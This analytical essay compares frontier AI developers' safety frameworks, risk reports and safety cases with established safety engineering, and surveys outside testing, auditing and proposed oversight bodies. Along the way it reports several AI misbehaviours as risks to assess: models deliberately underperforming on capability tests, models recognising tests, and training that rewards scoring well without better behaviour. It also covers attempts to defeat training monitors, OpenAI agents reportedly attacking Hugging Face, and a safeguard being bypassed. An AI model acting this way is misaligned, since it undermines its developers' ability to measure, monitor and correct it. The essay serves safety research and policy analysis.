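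### Jailbreaks and the evidence of success

Karnofsky's best evidence that an imperfect policy can improve safety is Anthropic's resistance to jailbreaks. He believes the company would not have reached its present level of resistance without something very much like the policy. Researchers prioritized the weapons classifiers largely because the policy created pressure to do so.

He thinks coordination mattered at least as much as research. Teams had to build the classifiers into the company's products, keep them fast and cheap, update them, deal with customers whose harmless requests the classifiers blocked, decide whom to exempt, and persuade partners selling model access to run the same protections. Many of the people involved had other priorities and their own opinions about what was dangerous. A public goal with an officer responsible for it gave them a reason to cooperate.

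Anthropic also benefited from publishing a report, when it introduced its ASL-3 protections, on why it believed they met the standard. When staff later wanted to change a classifier or grant an exemption, colleagues often pointed out that they would have to explain the change in the next update. This serves part of the purpose of the impact analysis that IEC 61508 requires before a modification, but it is weaker because nobody outside the company has to accept the explanation.

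Karnofsky considers the results on security mixed. Anthropic worked hard to limit how fast data can leave its network, which makes it harder to steal a large file of model weights. He thinks this was a reasonable bet, but worries that the company neglected many small, unglamorous improvements that would have protected it against a wider range of attacks. A team that starts from a prominent threat and works backwards can easily make this mistake, and a systematic hazard analysis is meant to prevent it.

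Karnofsky led the revision of the policy he is judging, and nobody can observe how Anthropic would have acted without one. He is also unsure whether the resistance to jailbreaks was worth the effort. Still, his account is plausible because outsiders find jailbreaks every week and a bug bounty pays for reports, so Anthropic quickly learns when a safeguard fails. It has no comparable way to learn that it has accepted too much risk.

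### Risk Reports and safety cases

In his 2026 essay, Karnofsky distinguishes a safety case, which is meant to show that a developer has met a particular standard, from a Risk Report, which only has to describe the current level of risk, "whatever it is".

Suppose the trip on the example tank let the pressure exceed the design limit once in 1,500 years. A risk report would only have to state this rate accurately. A safety case would have to show a rate of no more than once in 10,000 years, so it would fail, and the operator could not start the plant until someone improved the trip.

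A Risk Report therefore gives a measurement of risk but no limit to compare it with. It improves on a capability test because it covers the risk that remains after safeguards. But rating that risk "low" or "moderate" doesn't establish how low it needs to be. Anthropic answers that question by weighing the risk against the benefits as the company sees them.

The two documents have grown more alike in form. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) sets out a core argument about misaligned models in eight numbered claims, two of which have sub-claims. The seventh claim is that the company's threat modelling is sufficient, which at least gives critics a definite statement to challenge. The report also lists limitations, including the possibility that models recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes. It includes a review by Claude, but IEC 61508 would be unlikely to accept Claude as an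 independent assessor because it belongs to the product family under assessment.

Anthropic expresses many of the claims in words. It says harm from some kinds of misalignment is "likely to be mitigated", and harm from another is only "somewhat likely" to be. Campos complained about the word "unlikely" in the first version of the policy, and the same complaint applies to any such word without a stated probability. He also wanted an upper limit on the probability, which a Risk Report does not have to set.

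Karnofsky admits that nothing in the policy guarantees a good report. He hopes outsiders will compare different companies' reports and that the resulting pressure will improve them. That would require other companies to publish similar reports.

### A record that would count against the reply

Defenders can excuse almost any fault in the frameworks by calling the frameworks first versions, unless they also say when that excuse will no longer apply. Campos asked for progress within five years, which would give Anthropic until September 2028. By then, it should be possible to tell whether changes to the frameworks have brought them closer to assurance.

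Requirements that loosen shortly before a company has to meet them would be strong evidence against the reply. Anthropic dropped its promise to define the next safety level less than two months before it first applied ASL-3 protections, and narrowed the security standard eight days before it applied them. It rewrote the policy about eight months before declaring that it had met the threshold for automated research. One innocent explanation is that a company often discovers what a requirement involves only when it tries to meet it. That explanation would be more convincing if some requirements had become stricter at the same times, or if someone independent had approved the changes.

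The reply would also fail if improvement came mainly after accidents, as Campos feared when he mentioned aviation. OpenAI, for example, strengthened the isolation of its research systems after its agents had broken into Hugging Face. One incident does not establish a pattern, but defenders who expect frameworks to improve through practice should be able to name important safeguards that developers added before anything went wrong, and Anthropic's weapons classifiers are a good candidate.

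The easier parts of assurance provide the most telling evidence about this reply. Developers have understandably not managed in three years to produce a reliable estimate of the chance of an AI-assisted pandemic. But a hazard log, a named method of hazard analysis and a provisional limit on acceptable risk need no scientific breakthrough, and critics have been asking for a systematic search and a stated limit since 2023. Developers could have added rough versions whenever they revised their frameworks. If these are still missing in 2028, lack of time will no longer explain their absence.

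## Whether published frontier safety cases meet the established meaning

Whether frontier safety frameworks can mature into real assurance depends partly on the safety cases they lead to. An established safety case has five features that are easy to look for: it defines the operating context, argues that the system meets a risk threshold set in advance, starts from a hazard analysis, draws evidence from the system's whole life, and records the strongest arguments against its own claims. In 2024, researchers began to work out what this would mean for frontier models, and developers have since published documents with some of these features.

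### Four kinds of argument

In *Safety Cases* (2024), Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues sorted the possible arguments into four kinds and illustrated each with a reason why a robber might not steal a diamond.

| Argument | Claim about the AI system | The robber | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inability | It could not cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting | Is an infant | Models become more capable |
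| Control | It could not cause one under the restrictions in place | Is in jail | Attackers or the model may get round the restrictions |
| Trustworthiness | It could cause one but reliably behaves as intended | Does not steal | Rare inputs or new situations may change its behaviour |
| Deference | A credible AI adviser judges it safe | Cannot reach the diamond, says the head of security | Someone must first show that the adviser is trustworthy |

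Engineers also use inability arguments. For example, it follows from physics that a power reactor can't explode like an atomic bomb, because its fuel is far too weakly enriched. For an AI model, the argument rests on tests. Developers choose harmless proxy tasks that anyone planning the real attack would have to be able to do, such as answering questions about weapons development, and show that the model fails them even after further training on worked examples.

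Clymer and colleagues based their overall method on failure modes and effects analysis, in which engineers examine how each part of a system could fail. An AI developer would describe the system and its setting, list unacceptable outcomes, and justify its assumptions about the setting. It would then divide the system into smaller parts and examine how these could cause one of those outcomes, alone or together. The system includes both the models and the staff who review flagged answers. This method is much closer to hazard analysis than a set of capability tests is, although the developer still starts from outcomes it has thought of.

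### From a framework to a safety case

Buhl and colleagues distinguished a safety case, which covers one system, from a framework, which is a company's policy for all its frontier models. They said that a developer making a safety case would have to show both that it had followed its framework and that following the framework keeps the risk acceptable.

Suppose a framework requires stronger safeguards once a model scores 60% on a weapons test, and a new model scores 50%. The developer complies with the framework without adding those safeguards, but a safety case would also have to explain why a model that scores 59% is safe enough without them.

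Buhl and colleagues keep the traditional burden of proof, under which a system counts as unsafe until someone argues convincingly that it is safe. They also want developers to begin the safety case while designing the system and to keep updating the case after release. A developer that claims a safeguard stops a certain share of harmful requests should track the share it actually stops.

They disagree with Khlaaf and Myers West about context. They expect it to be broad usually, with many people using a system for open-ended purposes, but accept that future safety cases may have to cover narrower applications.

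Their sample threshold is a yearly chance below one in 10 million of an event that kills at least 1,000 people. Clymer and colleagues give 0.1% as an example of an acceptable chance of catastrophe during a deployment. For a one-year deployment, that is 10,000 times higher, though the two papers define catastrophe slightly differently. Neither group claims to have derived its figure from what society would accept.

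Buhl and colleagues advise decision-makers not to rely on early safety cases, because the methods are still experimental. They still want developers to write such cases, since practice should improve the methods. They say nobody should deploy a sufficiently advanced system until an adequate safety case is possible.

### The cyber template, claim by claim

The UK AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) worked with researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI on a more detailed example. In *Safety case template for frontier AI*, Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) set out how a developer could argue that a model is not capable enough to significantly increase the risk of cyberattacks. They did not test a real model.

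The template uses the Claims Arguments Evidence notation. It breaks each broad claim into narrower ones and gives an argument for why the narrower claims would establish the broad one. Evidence supports the narrowest claims. Goemans and colleagues also record "defeaters", reasons why a claim might be false despite the evidence.

The main claims are these:

1. **The system poses no unacceptable risk.** Goemans and colleagues state this threshold in words, because they don't think anyone can yet connect test results to a numerical one. They call this "the most intellectually honest" approach and leave others to decide what is acceptable.
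2. **It poses no unacceptable cyber risk.** This is one of several risk areas, alongside weapons and loss of control. The developer would have to show that the list of areas is complete and that the individual risks do not add up to too much. The suggested support includes outside assessments and hazard analyses such as STPA.
3. **It poses no unacceptable risk of new kinds of attack.** Nobody can test for an attack that nobody has imagined. The evidence is therefore a monitoring programme, a plan for revising the safety case and a plan for taking the model offline. The defeaters are that harm may happen too quickly for the developer to respond, and that a company has strong reasons not to withdraw a product.
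4. **It does not give dangerous help with known kinds of attack.** The developer describes combinations of attacker, method and target. In the worked example, the model must not raise a technical non-expert to the level of a cybersecurity apprentice at finding and exploiting weaknesses in critical infrastructure. One defeater is that governments keep some methods of attack secret.
5. **It scores too low on the proxy tasks.** The tasks are "capture the flag" exercises, in which a player breaks into a practice system to find a hidden piece of text. The score must stay below the level expected of an apprentice.
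6. **The tasks and the passing score are suitable.** Experiments with people of different skill levels could support this. Evaluators under commercial pressure might, however, choose tasks that the model does badly.
7. **The tests brought out the model's full ability.** The evaluators try different prompts, add tools and train the model on similar tasks. An attacker might still have better training data, or the model might deliberately underperform.

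The third claim leads to no tests of the model, and the seventh is very hard to prove. Goemans and colleagues also assume some claims without evidence, such as that they have identified every important reason a test might underestimate a model. A reader can at least see where these assumptions are, which is much harder in a report that lists test results and then declares a model safe.

The template treats each claim as simply true or false. Goemans and colleagues suggest that future versions could assign probabilities, and an invented example shows why that matters. Suppose a conclusion rests on eight independent claims and the developer is 95% sure of each. The chance that they all hold is

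0.95<sup>8</sup> ≈ 66%

The argument fails somewhere in the other 34% of cases. A failure would not necessarily lead to a catastrophe, but if even one in 100 did, the risk would be about 0.34%, more than three times the 0.1% that Clymer and colleagues give as an example.

### The inability argument in 2026

Developers can no longer make this argument for the leading models. Its fifth claim requires a model to do badly on tasks that a cybersecurity apprentice could manage, and these models no longer do. A month before OpenAI placed GPT-6 Astra at its highest cyber threshold, eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that an unreleased model had accessed outside systems during internal cyber testing.

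Anthropic now relies at least partly on safeguards. In its system card for Claude Mythos 5, it wrote that breaking the model's cyber safeguards was "extremely difficult (though not impossible)". A developer would have no reason to make that claim about a model incapable of serious harm.

The incidents of 2026 also exposed a gap in the fourth claim. Each of the template's examples begins with a human attacker who gets help from a model. In 2024, Goemans and colleagues regarded threats from AI systems acting on their own as speculative and left them for later research. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, they were not helping a human attacker. A developer could have shown that a model was useless to amateurs without considering whether it might attack on its own.

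Clymer and colleagues had expected inability arguments to stop working as AI systems became more powerful. They rated tests of dangerous capabilities as practical and potentially strong, but weak for very powerful systems, because they thought a system that could automate half of all cognitive work in a large economy would probably have some of those capabilities. Buhl and colleagues also expected other arguments to replace inability arguments, and warned that the replacements had less science behind them.

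The argument still holds for less capable models and can form part of a larger case. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (April 2026) on Claude Mythos Preview examines how well the model can keep secrets and reason without revealing its reasoning. A model that is bad at both would be less able to carry out a hidden plan, even if it could write dangerous software.

### The York objections

Feakins and colleagues reviewed the research on frontier safety cases from the viewpoint of safety engineering. They note that none of the work they list had been formally peer reviewed, and they think the researchers behind it have moved away from the practice they claim to follow.

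The York researchers object mainly to safety cases that begin at deployment. This is a fair criticism of the cyber template and of Clymer and colleagues, who say they "specifically focus on deployment decisions". It is less fair to Buhl and colleagues, whose proposal covers a system's whole life. The York researchers acknowledge that it does so briefly.

Critics also fault a 2025 paper by researchers at the AI Security Institute for proposing separate safety cases for different stages, such as pretraining. A choice in one stage can create a problem in another. For example, if a developer leaves dangerous virology papers in the training data, the finished model needs stronger safeguards. Separate cases could each look sound even if nobody had examined how the two decisions interact.

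Another objection concerns the template's claim about new kinds of cyberattack, which goes straight from evidence to conclusion with no argument in between. This may look like a mistake in drawing the diagram, but the missing argument would be difficult to write. It would have to run roughly as follows:

1. The developer will notice any new kind of attack.
2. It will then be able and willing to withdraw the model.
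3. It will do both before the harm becomes unacceptable.
4. New kinds of attack therefore pose no unacceptable risk.

The template's own defeaters cast doubt on the second and third steps. If the developer had published the model's weights, it could not withdraw them. Writing out the argument would therefore have shown that the evidence supports only the weaker claim that the developer has prepared to respond to new attacks.

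The broadest York objection is about precedent. Clymer, Buhl and their co-authors recommend safety cases partly because other industries use them. Feakins and colleagues argue that this precedent no longer supports the recommendation if the recommended safety cases leave out the methods those industries use. They cite a proposal by Clymer and colleagues to turn parts of safety cases into fixed standards, although safety cases came into use largely because fixed rules were too rigid.

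The precedent is much less persuasive without hazard logs, requirements derived from the hazards and a named person who accepts the remaining risk. But Buhl and colleagues also give reasons for safety cases that do not depend on it, such as making hidden assumptions visible. The cyber template is also closer to established practice than the objection implies. Goemans and colleagues drew on safety case templates for autonomous vehicles that Bloomfield and Khlaaf had written with others, and thank Bloomfield for his comments.

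Khlaaf and Myers West's main complaint about safety cases is that developers may use them to choose a target instead of showing that they have met one. The cyber template avoids this because Goemans and colleagues expect someone other than the developer to set the acceptable level of risk before the argument begins. But there is no agreed level today, and a developer that set its own would be doing what Khlaaf and Myers West object to.

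### The risk of arguing oneself into safety

Greenblatt, the Redwood Research analyst who doubted that companies would meet a high bar, also thinks that writing a safety case biases researchers towards finding a model safe. In 2025, he argued for publishing risk reports instead. Feakins and colleagues quote him as saying that safety cases have bad "epistemic effects" and summarise his advice as concentrating on collecting evidence.

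In 2006, a British Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Contractors had recently completed a safety case for the Nimrod fleet. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found that the safety case had missed serious dangers, partly because the people involved assumed that an aircraft with a long record of successful flights was safe anyway. He proposed replacing safety cases with "risk cases" so that people would concentrate on what could go wrong.

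Clymer and colleagues adapted this idea by proposing that outside experts write a risk case against the system while the developer writes a safety case for it, with a regulator hearing both sides, as in a trial. Feakins and colleagues reply that Haddon-Cave wanted risk cases to replace safety cases and that the UK Ministry of Defence considered and rejected the idea. The method is therefore not established practice, but a paid opponent might still find gaps in a developer's argument.

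Although the York researchers criticise the field, they agree with Greenblatt in part. They call a case written to confirm a decision "paper safety", and say that a proper case should bring together evidence about risks throughout development. This would reduce the bias, since a team that looks for hazards before building a system has less to defend, but it would not remove it, because the developer still wants to release the product. Experience with the method may not remove it either, since the Nimrod's flawed safety case came from an industry that had long used safety cases.

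People writing a risk report face one less source of pressure because they do not have to reach a particular conclusion, but they still work for the company whose models they describe. In a trial of the format, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) found a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk that misaligned behaviour by Anthropic's models would contribute substantially to a later catastrophe. Anthropic published the report with separate reviews by its own staff and METR, which help readers see where informed people disagree with the report.

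### Three developer documents

The table compares three developer documents against the features of an established safety case. None is a complete safety case, and OpenAI's document gives guidelines for writing one.

| | Anthropic's ASL-3 safeguards report (May 2025) | Anthropic's Risk Report (August 2026) | OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
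| Defined context | Weapons misuse through Anthropic's products, and theft of model weights by stated kinds of attackers | Anthropic's models, including some that only its staff use, up to 15 July 2026 | Frontier runs of reinforcement learning |
| Threshold | A standard in words, with no tolerable rate of failure | None; the report rates the level of risk | An aspiration to rigorous safety cases |
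| Hazard analysis | Threat modelling for hazards chosen beforehand | Threat models for selected catastrophic risks | Depends on the documents for each run |
| Evidence from the whole life cycle | Mostly safeguards for the finished model and monitoring after release | Changes in ratings after incidents; the separate April update also covers training | Documentation before a run continues |
| Counter-arguments | Attempts to break the safeguards | Stated limitations, and a METR review of one section | Depends on the documents for each run |

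Even Google DeepMind's document on scheming, which the company does call a safety case, lacks a hazard log.

#### Anthropic's ASL-3 safeguards report

Anthropic could no longer rule out that Claude Opus 4 had crossed the first weapons threshold, so it argues in its report that its safeguards are good enough, without claiming that the model is incapable of helping with weapons. This report is the closest of the three documents to the basic form of a safety case, because Anthropic tries to show that it has met a requirement in a published standard. But Anthropic set that requirement itself and had recently narrowed part of it.

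Anthropic's policy at the time said that the safeguards should be "robust to persistent attempts to misuse the capability". Anthropic did not set a limit on how many attempts may succeed or how likely a successful attack may be, so two people can look at the same jailbreak results and disagree about whether a safeguard is "robust". By contrast, the pressure trip on the example tank had to work on at least 99.95% of demands, so its engineers could discover that their design was not good enough.

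The policy also required a compelling argument that the company had sufficiently mapped out the threats. This is a step towards hazard analysis because critics can challenge the claim that the mapping is complete. But the requirement applies to a danger the company had already selected, so it would not reveal a different kind of catastrophe.

In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Anthropic cites its experience with ASL-3 as evidence that such a standard is feasible. A later discovery shows how the argument for it can weaken. According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic disclosed that it had failed to notice a gap in its classifiers for eleven months, and it revised one of its chemical and biological risk ratings for the earlier period. The ASL-3 protections had been in force for less than 14 months when the report's coverage ended, so if the gap was in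 those protections, it lasted for most of that time.

A gap like this is a good reason to treat a safety case as a living document. If the case includes the claim that classifiers screen every relevant request, someone has to keep checking that they do. Similarly, engineers test the pressure trip every year because a valve that never has to close can stick without anyone noticing.

#### Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report

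The 186-page August report covers February to July 2026. It includes a model that Anthropic calls "Model 2" and does not plan to release, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). An assessment limited to public products would have missed this model, even though any risk it poses could affect Anthropic's own staff.

Anthropic raised its rating for the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", partly because of recent cybersecurity incidents. A good safety case's conclusion should change with new evidence, as the report's did here. But the ratings are words with no stated limit, so a reader can't tell how much the risk grew or how much more Anthropic would accept.

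The same problem affects the section on automated AI research. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* notes that the company kept the rating at "low" but with less confidence, because its best tests had become too easy for its models. Such tests can no longer measure how capable the models are. In a safety case, that would count against the claim, since the developer carries the burden of proof.

Anthropic has never claimed that its Risk Reports cover every hazard. In the first, from February 2026, it said it was focusing on "a small number of particularly salient catastrophic risks". This is a reasonable way to limit a report, but a safety case would also need to record the other risks and why the company set them aside. Feakins and colleagues think developers are already well placed to keep such a record, because the test results, system cards and research on possible harms that they publish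 could go into it.

Anthropic has a better answer to the complaint that safety cases start at deployment. Its April update on Mythos Preview includes evidence from monitoring training, attempts to defeat that monitoring, and an evaluation of the training environments. It also examines whether training had taught the model to score well on the company's measures without behaving better. The York team surveyed research from 2024 and 2025, so part of their criticism no longer applies to the most recent practice.

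Each report also covers only the period before its publication. Mowshowitz observes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that a coverage date a month before publication would have seemed fine a year earlier but now seems a long time ago. An aircraft's safety case can remain useful for years because the design changes slowly, but a Risk Report can describe its models accurately and still provide little information about a model released to customers the following month.

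#### OpenAI's safety cases for training

OpenAI's guidelines start earliest in a model's life, so researchers would make their argument while they can still change the training. The processes in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* instead apply to models that the company has released and, in some cases, to internal use where a model might get around human oversight.

The earlier start answers much of the York researchers' criticism about timing. It could also lead to the separate safety cases they warn against, unless OpenAI carries the arguments from each case into the next. For example, if the case for training a model relies on staff watching it closely, OpenAI has to explain in the case for release what will replace that supervision when millions of customers use the model.

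OpenAI also says in the *Frontier Governance Framework* that standards such as ISO 42001 inform its approach. ISO 42001 concerns how an organisation manages AI, and a company can follow an orderly process and still produce a dangerous model. Buhl and colleagues likewise say that a safety case must be about the outcome, so a developer can't make one merely by showing that it followed good procedures.

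OpenAI's guidelines describe rigorous safety cases as an aspiration, so the company does not appear to expect to meet the full standard yet. This is more candid than calling an ordinary test report a safety case, but it means a training run could continue with a case that everyone involved considers incomplete. The documentation would be a real test only if OpenAI decided before each run which results would stop it. OpenAI's main framework defines severe harm but gives no acceptable probability for it, so the people who write the first training cases will have to set that limit themselves or work without one.

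## Whether external testing and audit supply what is missing

Outsiders could make up for some of what developers' own safety cases lack. On 12 September 2026, Amodei promised outside evaluators "permanent, employee-level access" at Anthropic, in a post quoted in ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026). Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged something similar the same day. They were responding to public alarm about the pace of AI development, not to safety engineers, but their promises bear directly on the critics' claim that nobody independent judges the result.

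### Testing, auditing and judging

Outside scrutiny can mean testing a model, auditing whether a company follows its own policy, or judging whether the remaining risk is acceptable. In the tank example, a tester raises the pressure and checks that the trip closes the valve. An auditor checks the records to see whether the operator has tested the trip every year, as its procedures require. A regulator decides whether one burst in 10,000 years is rare enough and whether the evidence supports that figure. A tank could pass both the test and the audit and still burst more often than the regulator would accept.

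People have confused external testing with auditing since the first outside evaluations of frontier models. In *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, METR wrote that nobody should consider it to have "audited" GPT-4 or Claude. It described that early work as informal pilots or research collaborations that were done under non-disclosure agreements and provided no meaningful oversight.

External testing answers the least of the critique. An outside tester may find dangers that the company's staff missed, but another capability test is not a hazard analysis, and a low score doesn't show how much risk is acceptable. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons why testing only the final model is not enough: a model may do serious damage inside the company before release, much of the risk depends on the company's monitoring and procedures,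 and the model may recognise the test. Testing during development would partly answer the claim that the evidence comes only from tests at release.

An audit can establish whether a developer did what it promised. An auditor could check for a hazard analysis, a defined operating context and a safety case in the engineering sense if the developer's policy required them, but the developer can pass the audit without any that its policy leaves out.

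Only an independent judgement of the remaining risk fully answers the claim that nobody independent judges the result. It would also answer the claim that developers set their own thresholds, if the judge applied a limit the developer had not chosen. A judge with enough authority could reject a safety case that had no hazard analysis or operating context, or that relied only on tests at release.

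### The reviews in Anthropic's policy

Anthropic's policy provides for a yearly review of its procedures, which is an audit, and an external review of its Risk Reports, which is close to a judgement. Anthropic asks the external reviewers whether a report contains enough information, how strong its reasoning is, where they disagree with it and how the company could reduce the risk further. They see a version with few or no redactions and comment on whether the redactions in the public version are reasonable. They may publish criticism of the company, but not its confidential information.

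Anthropic chooses the reviewers after consulting its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Under version 3.0 of the policy, a reviewing organisation may have no financial interest in Anthropic, and the individual reviewers may have no close personal relationships with anyone there. The organisation should not depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies for its income. These conditions are sensible, but Anthropic itself decides whether a reviewer meets them.

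A full review is compulsory only if a report covers a model that could dramatically speed up the work of top research teams and the report is so heavily redacted that readers of the public version could not meaningfully assess its conclusions. In other cases, Anthropic has promised only to work towards such reviews. A critical review can't block a release, because Anthropic's executives make the final decision.

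METR has nevertheless had access to more evidence than the public. *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* lists the evidence METR used to review the February report's section on automated research, including five redacted passages, a draft of an internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions. METR has since reviewed two sections of the August report, publishing its reviews on 20 October and 5 November. By then, Anthropic had released both Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5, so neither review could have informed the release decisions in its published form.

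### Evaluators inside the companies

Embedded evaluators work inside a developer, with access to some of the systems its own researchers use. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic says it cannot publish all of its safety evidence because some of it would help malicious actors or reveal trade secrets. So it shows the unpublished evidence to evaluators and lets them publish their conclusions.

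CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, a Reuters report of 15 October, states that six METR employees have Anthropic hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR may question in public.

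Other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a non-profit reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of the August Risk Report, needs Anthropic's approval to publish. Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and wider publication rights after that review.

OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), reports that Apollo will have a team of six inside the company for four months. It will assess four claims:

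1. Training did not give the model an incentive to subvert its developers' intentions.
2. Strong evaluations and red-teaming do not bring out subversion.
3. Models have not attempted subversion during internal use.
4. OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind an attempt.

This is much closer to examining a safety case than testing a finished model once. The claim about incentives needs evidence from training, and the one about internal use needs records of what models have done. Apollo had recommended this approach in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), which proposed that evaluators try to verify or falsify developers' safety claims. Apollo also warned that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on decisions.

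The four claims still do not specify how much risk is acceptable. If Apollo reported that OpenAI would probably detect most attempts at subversion, OpenAI would have to decide whether that was enough.

Mowshowitz thinks that OpenAI chose credible partners but that the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access Altman pledged. OpenAI gives each evaluator the access its assessment needs. It can ask for redactions of confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but it cannot ask for them merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how a redaction affects its conclusions.

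### Bodies outside the companies

In July, Hassabis proposed a US standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that polices American brokers under government oversight. According to TechCentral, AI companies would fund the body, but independent technical experts would hold most of its board seats. At first, developers would submit models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the assessments had proved effective, a model would have to pass them before its developer could deploy it in the United States.

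That last step would give an outside examiner the power that most other arrangements lack. The body would also set its own benchmarks, so each developer would no longer choose its own pass mark. But according to The Indian Express, the examination would consist mostly of tests for cyber, biological and other national security risks, and for deceptive behaviour. A pass would not require a hazard analysis or a defined operating context unless the body added those requirements.

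Tom Wheeler, a former chair of the US Federal Communications Commission, doubts that the voluntary stage would achieve much. According to TechCentral, he observed that comparable bodies, such as the Basel committee on banking, worked because breaking the rules carried real penalties. Amodei had argued in June for a federal agency like the FAA, with legal power to block unsafe models.

The US government had already shown that it could stop a model without any such body. In June, it placed Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 under export controls within days of their launch, after Amazon researchers got past one of Fable's safeguards. Anthropic disabled both models worldwide and restored access two weeks later, after a negotiation that it said had no rules, protocol or playbook. Anthropic could not have known in advance what it had to demonstrate.

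In September, The Information reported that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were planning an industry body provisionally called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. Stan (2026) notes in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that the companies had first wanted federal oversight. According to Li Jia in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, the body would support outside testing before release, set rules for reporting incidents, define how companies should carry out their voluntary promises, and accredit auditors. Its planners had not decided whether it should test models itself. They hoped to launch it at the end of 2026 or early in 2027.

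On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The National Law Review describes four layers in the accord: internal controls, an internal team that checks them, an external auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee that makes sure the company fixes any problems. The external layer is mainly an audit, because the outsider assesses whether the controls work as the company intended, and controls that work as intended can still leave too much risk.

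The accord is voluntary and carries no penalties of its own. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that broadly welcomes it, points out that the Federal Trade Commission might act against a company that breaks a public promise. Cato also asks who would decide whether controls are "robust", since the accord doesn't define the word.

Two California bills from 2025 took other routes. As introduced, SB 813 would have let the state attorney general approve private bodies to certify AI models. Certified developers would have gained some protection against lawsuits over injury or damage, which gave them a reason to seek certification. AB 1405 would have required AI auditors to register with the state and given the public a way to report auditors' misconduct, but it did not set a standard for how safe a model should be.

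Australia has announced the most demanding plan for legally required examination. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) reports that on 10 November the government promised to require frontier AI companies to allow independent evaluation, with a new regulator and significant penalties. The government has not yet published draft legislation or said which models the rules will cover.

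| Arrangement | Main activity | Who chooses the examiner | Standard | Can failure stop a release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's yearly compliance review | Auditing | Anthropic | Anthropic's own procedures | No |
| Anthropic's external review of Risk Reports | Judging, as advice | Anthropic, after consulting its board and trust | Set questions, but no limit on risk | No |
| Embedded evaluators at Anthropic | Testing and judging, as advice | Anthropic | No common standard | No such power announced |
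| Embedded evaluators at OpenAI | Testing safety claims | OpenAI | Separate aims for each evaluator | No such power announced |
| Hassabis's standards body | Testing | The body would examine models itself | The body's benchmarks | Not at first; later, in the US |
| Standards Authority for Frontier AI | Setting standards and accrediting auditors | Undecided | Not yet written | Undecided |
| White House accord | Auditing | Each company | "Robust" controls, undefined | No |
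| California SB 813, as introduced | Certifying models | The developer, from approved bodies | The certifying body's plan, approved by the state | No, but the developer would lack legal protection |
| California AB 1405, as introduced | Regulating auditors | The company, from registered auditors | Rules for auditors, not for models | No |
| Australia's planned law | Independent evaluation | Not yet specified | Not yet specified | Penalties planned; power to stop a release not specified |

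### Auditors without an agreed standard

An external examination can still have value when the company chooses its own examiner, though the choice gives the company an advantage. Listed companies choose their auditors, but those auditors apply accounting standards that the client did not write, and in many countries a public body inspects their work. Under IEC 61508, a company can likewise appoint its own assessor, who has a detailed standard to apply.

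AI auditors have little of this support. According to the National Law Review, the accord sets no qualifications for auditors, no test of their independence, no methods and no duty to publish the results. The UK's AI Security Institute, in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), said in October that it wanted to help establish best practice that could later inform formal standards, not to impose requirements on developers.

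Chen, Rabanser and colleagues write in *Emerging trends in AI agent evaluation* that it remains unclear what counts as a good evaluation, or even what evaluators need to evaluate. An evaluator has to study every step an AI agent took, because the agent may have reached the right result by a shortcut. Laboratory results may also fail to carry over to a particular use, which is close to the critics' point about operating context.

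Without a common standard, an auditor can only hold each company to its own promises, so a company can improve its result by promising less. A shared standard would remove that incentive, and the planned Standards Authority could supply one. But if only Google, OpenAI and Anthropic wrote the standard, they would still be setting their own thresholds.

### The size and funding of evaluators

The organisations doing this work are small compared with the companies they examine. METR said in August that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months, a large sum for a non-profit but less than a thousandth of the $81 billion Anthropic raised in its stock market listing. METR's review of OpenAI's internal monitoring was the work of one METR employee and one from Redwood Research over three weeks. They found several new vulnerabilities, but two people could hardly show in that time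 that no others remained.

Cost also limits testing. Chen and colleagues report that evaluating several agents on one cybersecurity benchmark cost tens of thousands of dollars in computing credits. Agents also produce more records than people can read. Investigators of the Hugging Face attack used other AI agents to search the records, and acknowledged that this method had limitations and biases.

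METR takes no payment for its risk assessments, but it says that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon have provided it with access and tokens, the units in which companies measure the use of their models. An evaluator in this position can criticise a developer without losing a fee, but it may lose the access it needs for its next study.

Government testers may be no better equipped. ETV Bharat reports industry concerns that the US government's AI testing centre lacks the expertise and funding to examine increasingly complex models.

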